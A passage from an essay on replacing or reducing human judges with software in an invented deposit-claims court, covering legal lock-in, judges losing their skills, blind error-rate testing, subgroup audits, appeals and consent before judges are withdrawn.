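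The best argument for the view that a human decision is owed regardless is role-reversibility, the idea that those who judge should be open to judgment themselves. If the invented court's software made 40 errors a year and its judges made 80, supporters of this view would have to accept 40 more wrong rulings a year, as well as 10,000 hours of work. That could be justified when a court sends someone to prison, but it is much harder to justify to the 40 tenants and landlords who would lose money because of it.

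On court cases, Huq is closer to his opponents than his title suggests. He thinks machines should not make decisions with an ethical or otherwise normative element, and he says that many civil and criminal cases have one. Deciding how much wear a landlord must tolerate arguably has such an element, but adding up three cleaning invoices does not. The two sides disagree more sharply over bail and sentencing. Huq thinks machines could plausibly make the predictions there, but defenders of role-reversal would object most strongly to this use because the defendant's liberty depends on the result.

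Neither view supports having a judge sign rulings without reading them. Huq would want the software tested and the rulings audited, and signing a ruling accomplishes neither. If the tenant is owed a human judgment, a signature on an unread ruling doesn't provide one.

### When the law is written into software

Withdrawing judges could also slow changes in the law. Crootof warns of "technological-legal lock-in", where rules become harder to change once a court has translated them into software. Judges change the law gradually. For example, one judge decides that long-staying tenants should not pay for a floor near the end of its life, others follow, and a higher court eventually approves. Judges also retire, and their successors bring newer attitudes. Software trained on rulings from 2020 to 2025 will keep reflecting the attitudes of those years until somebody retrains it. Even retraining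 will change little if most of the new rulings came from the software itself.

Whoever writes the software also settles questions that the law left open. Crootof describes an experiment in which groups of programmers automated the enforcement of a speed limit. Programs written to follow the letter of the law issued about 498 tickets on average, while those written to follow its intent issued 1.5 for the same driving. Even among the letter-of-the-law programs, the numbers varied enormously. A rule about "ordinary wear" leaves far more room for interpretation than a speed limit, and a tenant could not easily find out which interpretation a programmer had chosen.

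Human reviewers may not prevent this lock-in. Courts usually expect them to step in when a case is exceptional, but when social attitudes change, the outdated result becomes the typical one. A judge who sees the same deduction for old floors in every draft may come to regard it as the law. Crootof concedes that lock-in can be useful when a society wants to protect a rule from erosion, as it does with a constitution. A legislature might want to lock in a ban on charging tenants for ordinary wear, but it would be less willing to let a company's programmers lock in what counts as ordinary wear.

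Judges can lose their skills while they oversee automated decisions. Crootof cites evidence that pilots became worse at interpreting unusual data and keeping track of where they were after autopilots were introduced. A judge who has approved drafts for ten years may similarly struggle to decide a difficult claim from the original documents. The job might also attract different people. Crootof expects judging to lose some of its appeal if it comes to mean checking how a machine applied the rules.

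These warnings apply to sign-off as well as to full automation, so they are a reason to keep some judges deciding whole cases rather than to keep judges signing drafts. The invented court could set aside a random tenth of its claims for judges who work without the software. At an hour each, these claims would take 1,000 hours a year, the same as sign-off. The judges would stay in practice, their rulings would let the law develop, and the court would have a constant supply of human decisions to compare with the software's.

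Crootof also recommends regular retraining and planned obsolescence for court software, with a budget for both, because a court with no money for the next version will keep the old one. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, whom she cites, proposes replacing AI judges every three years to keep up with changing values.

### What evidence could justify withdrawing the judge?

A court that wants to reduce the judge's role should first compare the software's rulings with judges' rulings in a blind test. Volokh's test, as Crootof describes it, is whether software performs at least as well as roughly ten average performers in the field. The court could have judges and the software decide the same 1,000 claims separately, put all the rulings into the same format, and ask senior judges to look for errors without knowing which rulings came from the software. The senior judges would need the complete files,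 because a well-written ruling can hide an omission.

The invented court's software would fail. Judges who spend an hour on each claim leave 80 errors in 10,000 claims, so the panel should find about 8 errors in the judges' rulings and about 80 in the software's. If a later version made only 8 errors, its true error rate could still be anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 1.6 percent. The court could then say the software was about as good as its judges, but not that it was better. On questions of degree, such as how worn is too worn, the panel's members may disagree with each other, and the comparison can show only whether the software stays within the range of reasonable judges.

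A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate for a minority. Suppose the software gets 1 percent of claims wrong overall, but 5.5 percent of the 1,000 claims in which the tenant writes in a second language. A random audit of 500 files would include about 50 of these claims and find two or three errors, too few to reveal a pattern. The court should therefore draw extra files from groups it has reason to worry about. With 300 files from this group, it would expect to find 16 or 17 errors and would almost certainly notice the problem. It should also check who loses from the errors, because software that was wrong equally often about every group, but always in the landlord's favour, would not be fit to work alone.

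Appeals also provide evidence, but a low number of them proves little, because many people don't appeal a wrong ruling. A court can learn more by assigning claims at random to judges or to the software, then comparing how often the parties appeal and how often those appeals succeed. The person who hears the appeal must decide afresh and should not know whether a judge or the software made the first decision. If appeals against the software succeed no more often than appeals against judges, and audits of unappealed rulings also find few errors, the court has a reasonable case for withdrawing the human presence.

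It then needs the parties' informed consent, at least at first. They should know the error rates, the waiting times and their right to a judge before they choose, and a clause in a lease does not meet that standard. If a judge takes four months and the software takes a day, a tenant may pick the software only because they are short of money. If many people still chose it when a judge was available just as quickly, that would be good evidence that they don't mind losing the judge. Their consent would not bind anyone who chose differently.

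Deposit claims are a better place to gather this evidence than bail hearings. Crootof observes that people learn how far to trust a system by seeing it succeed and fail, and that courts can hardly experiment freely where someone's liberty is at stake. A wrong deposit ruling also does harm, but the court can usually remedy it with money.

Withdrawal could then happen in steps. The court might first end sign-off for undisputed claims and later for disputes about invoices, while judges kept the disputes about floors. Audits, the random tenth and the right of appeal would continue throughout. Before each step, the court should announce an error rate at which the judges will return, and keep enough judges to make that promise credible. Such a limit is much easier to agree on before the court has spent the savings.

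Testing cannot settle whether people are owed a human decision for its own sake. Someone who believes that only a person may send another person to prison has no reason to change their mind because the software passed an audit. Legislators have to decide which cases require a human judge on principle, and they should do so before a court begins withdrawing its judges.
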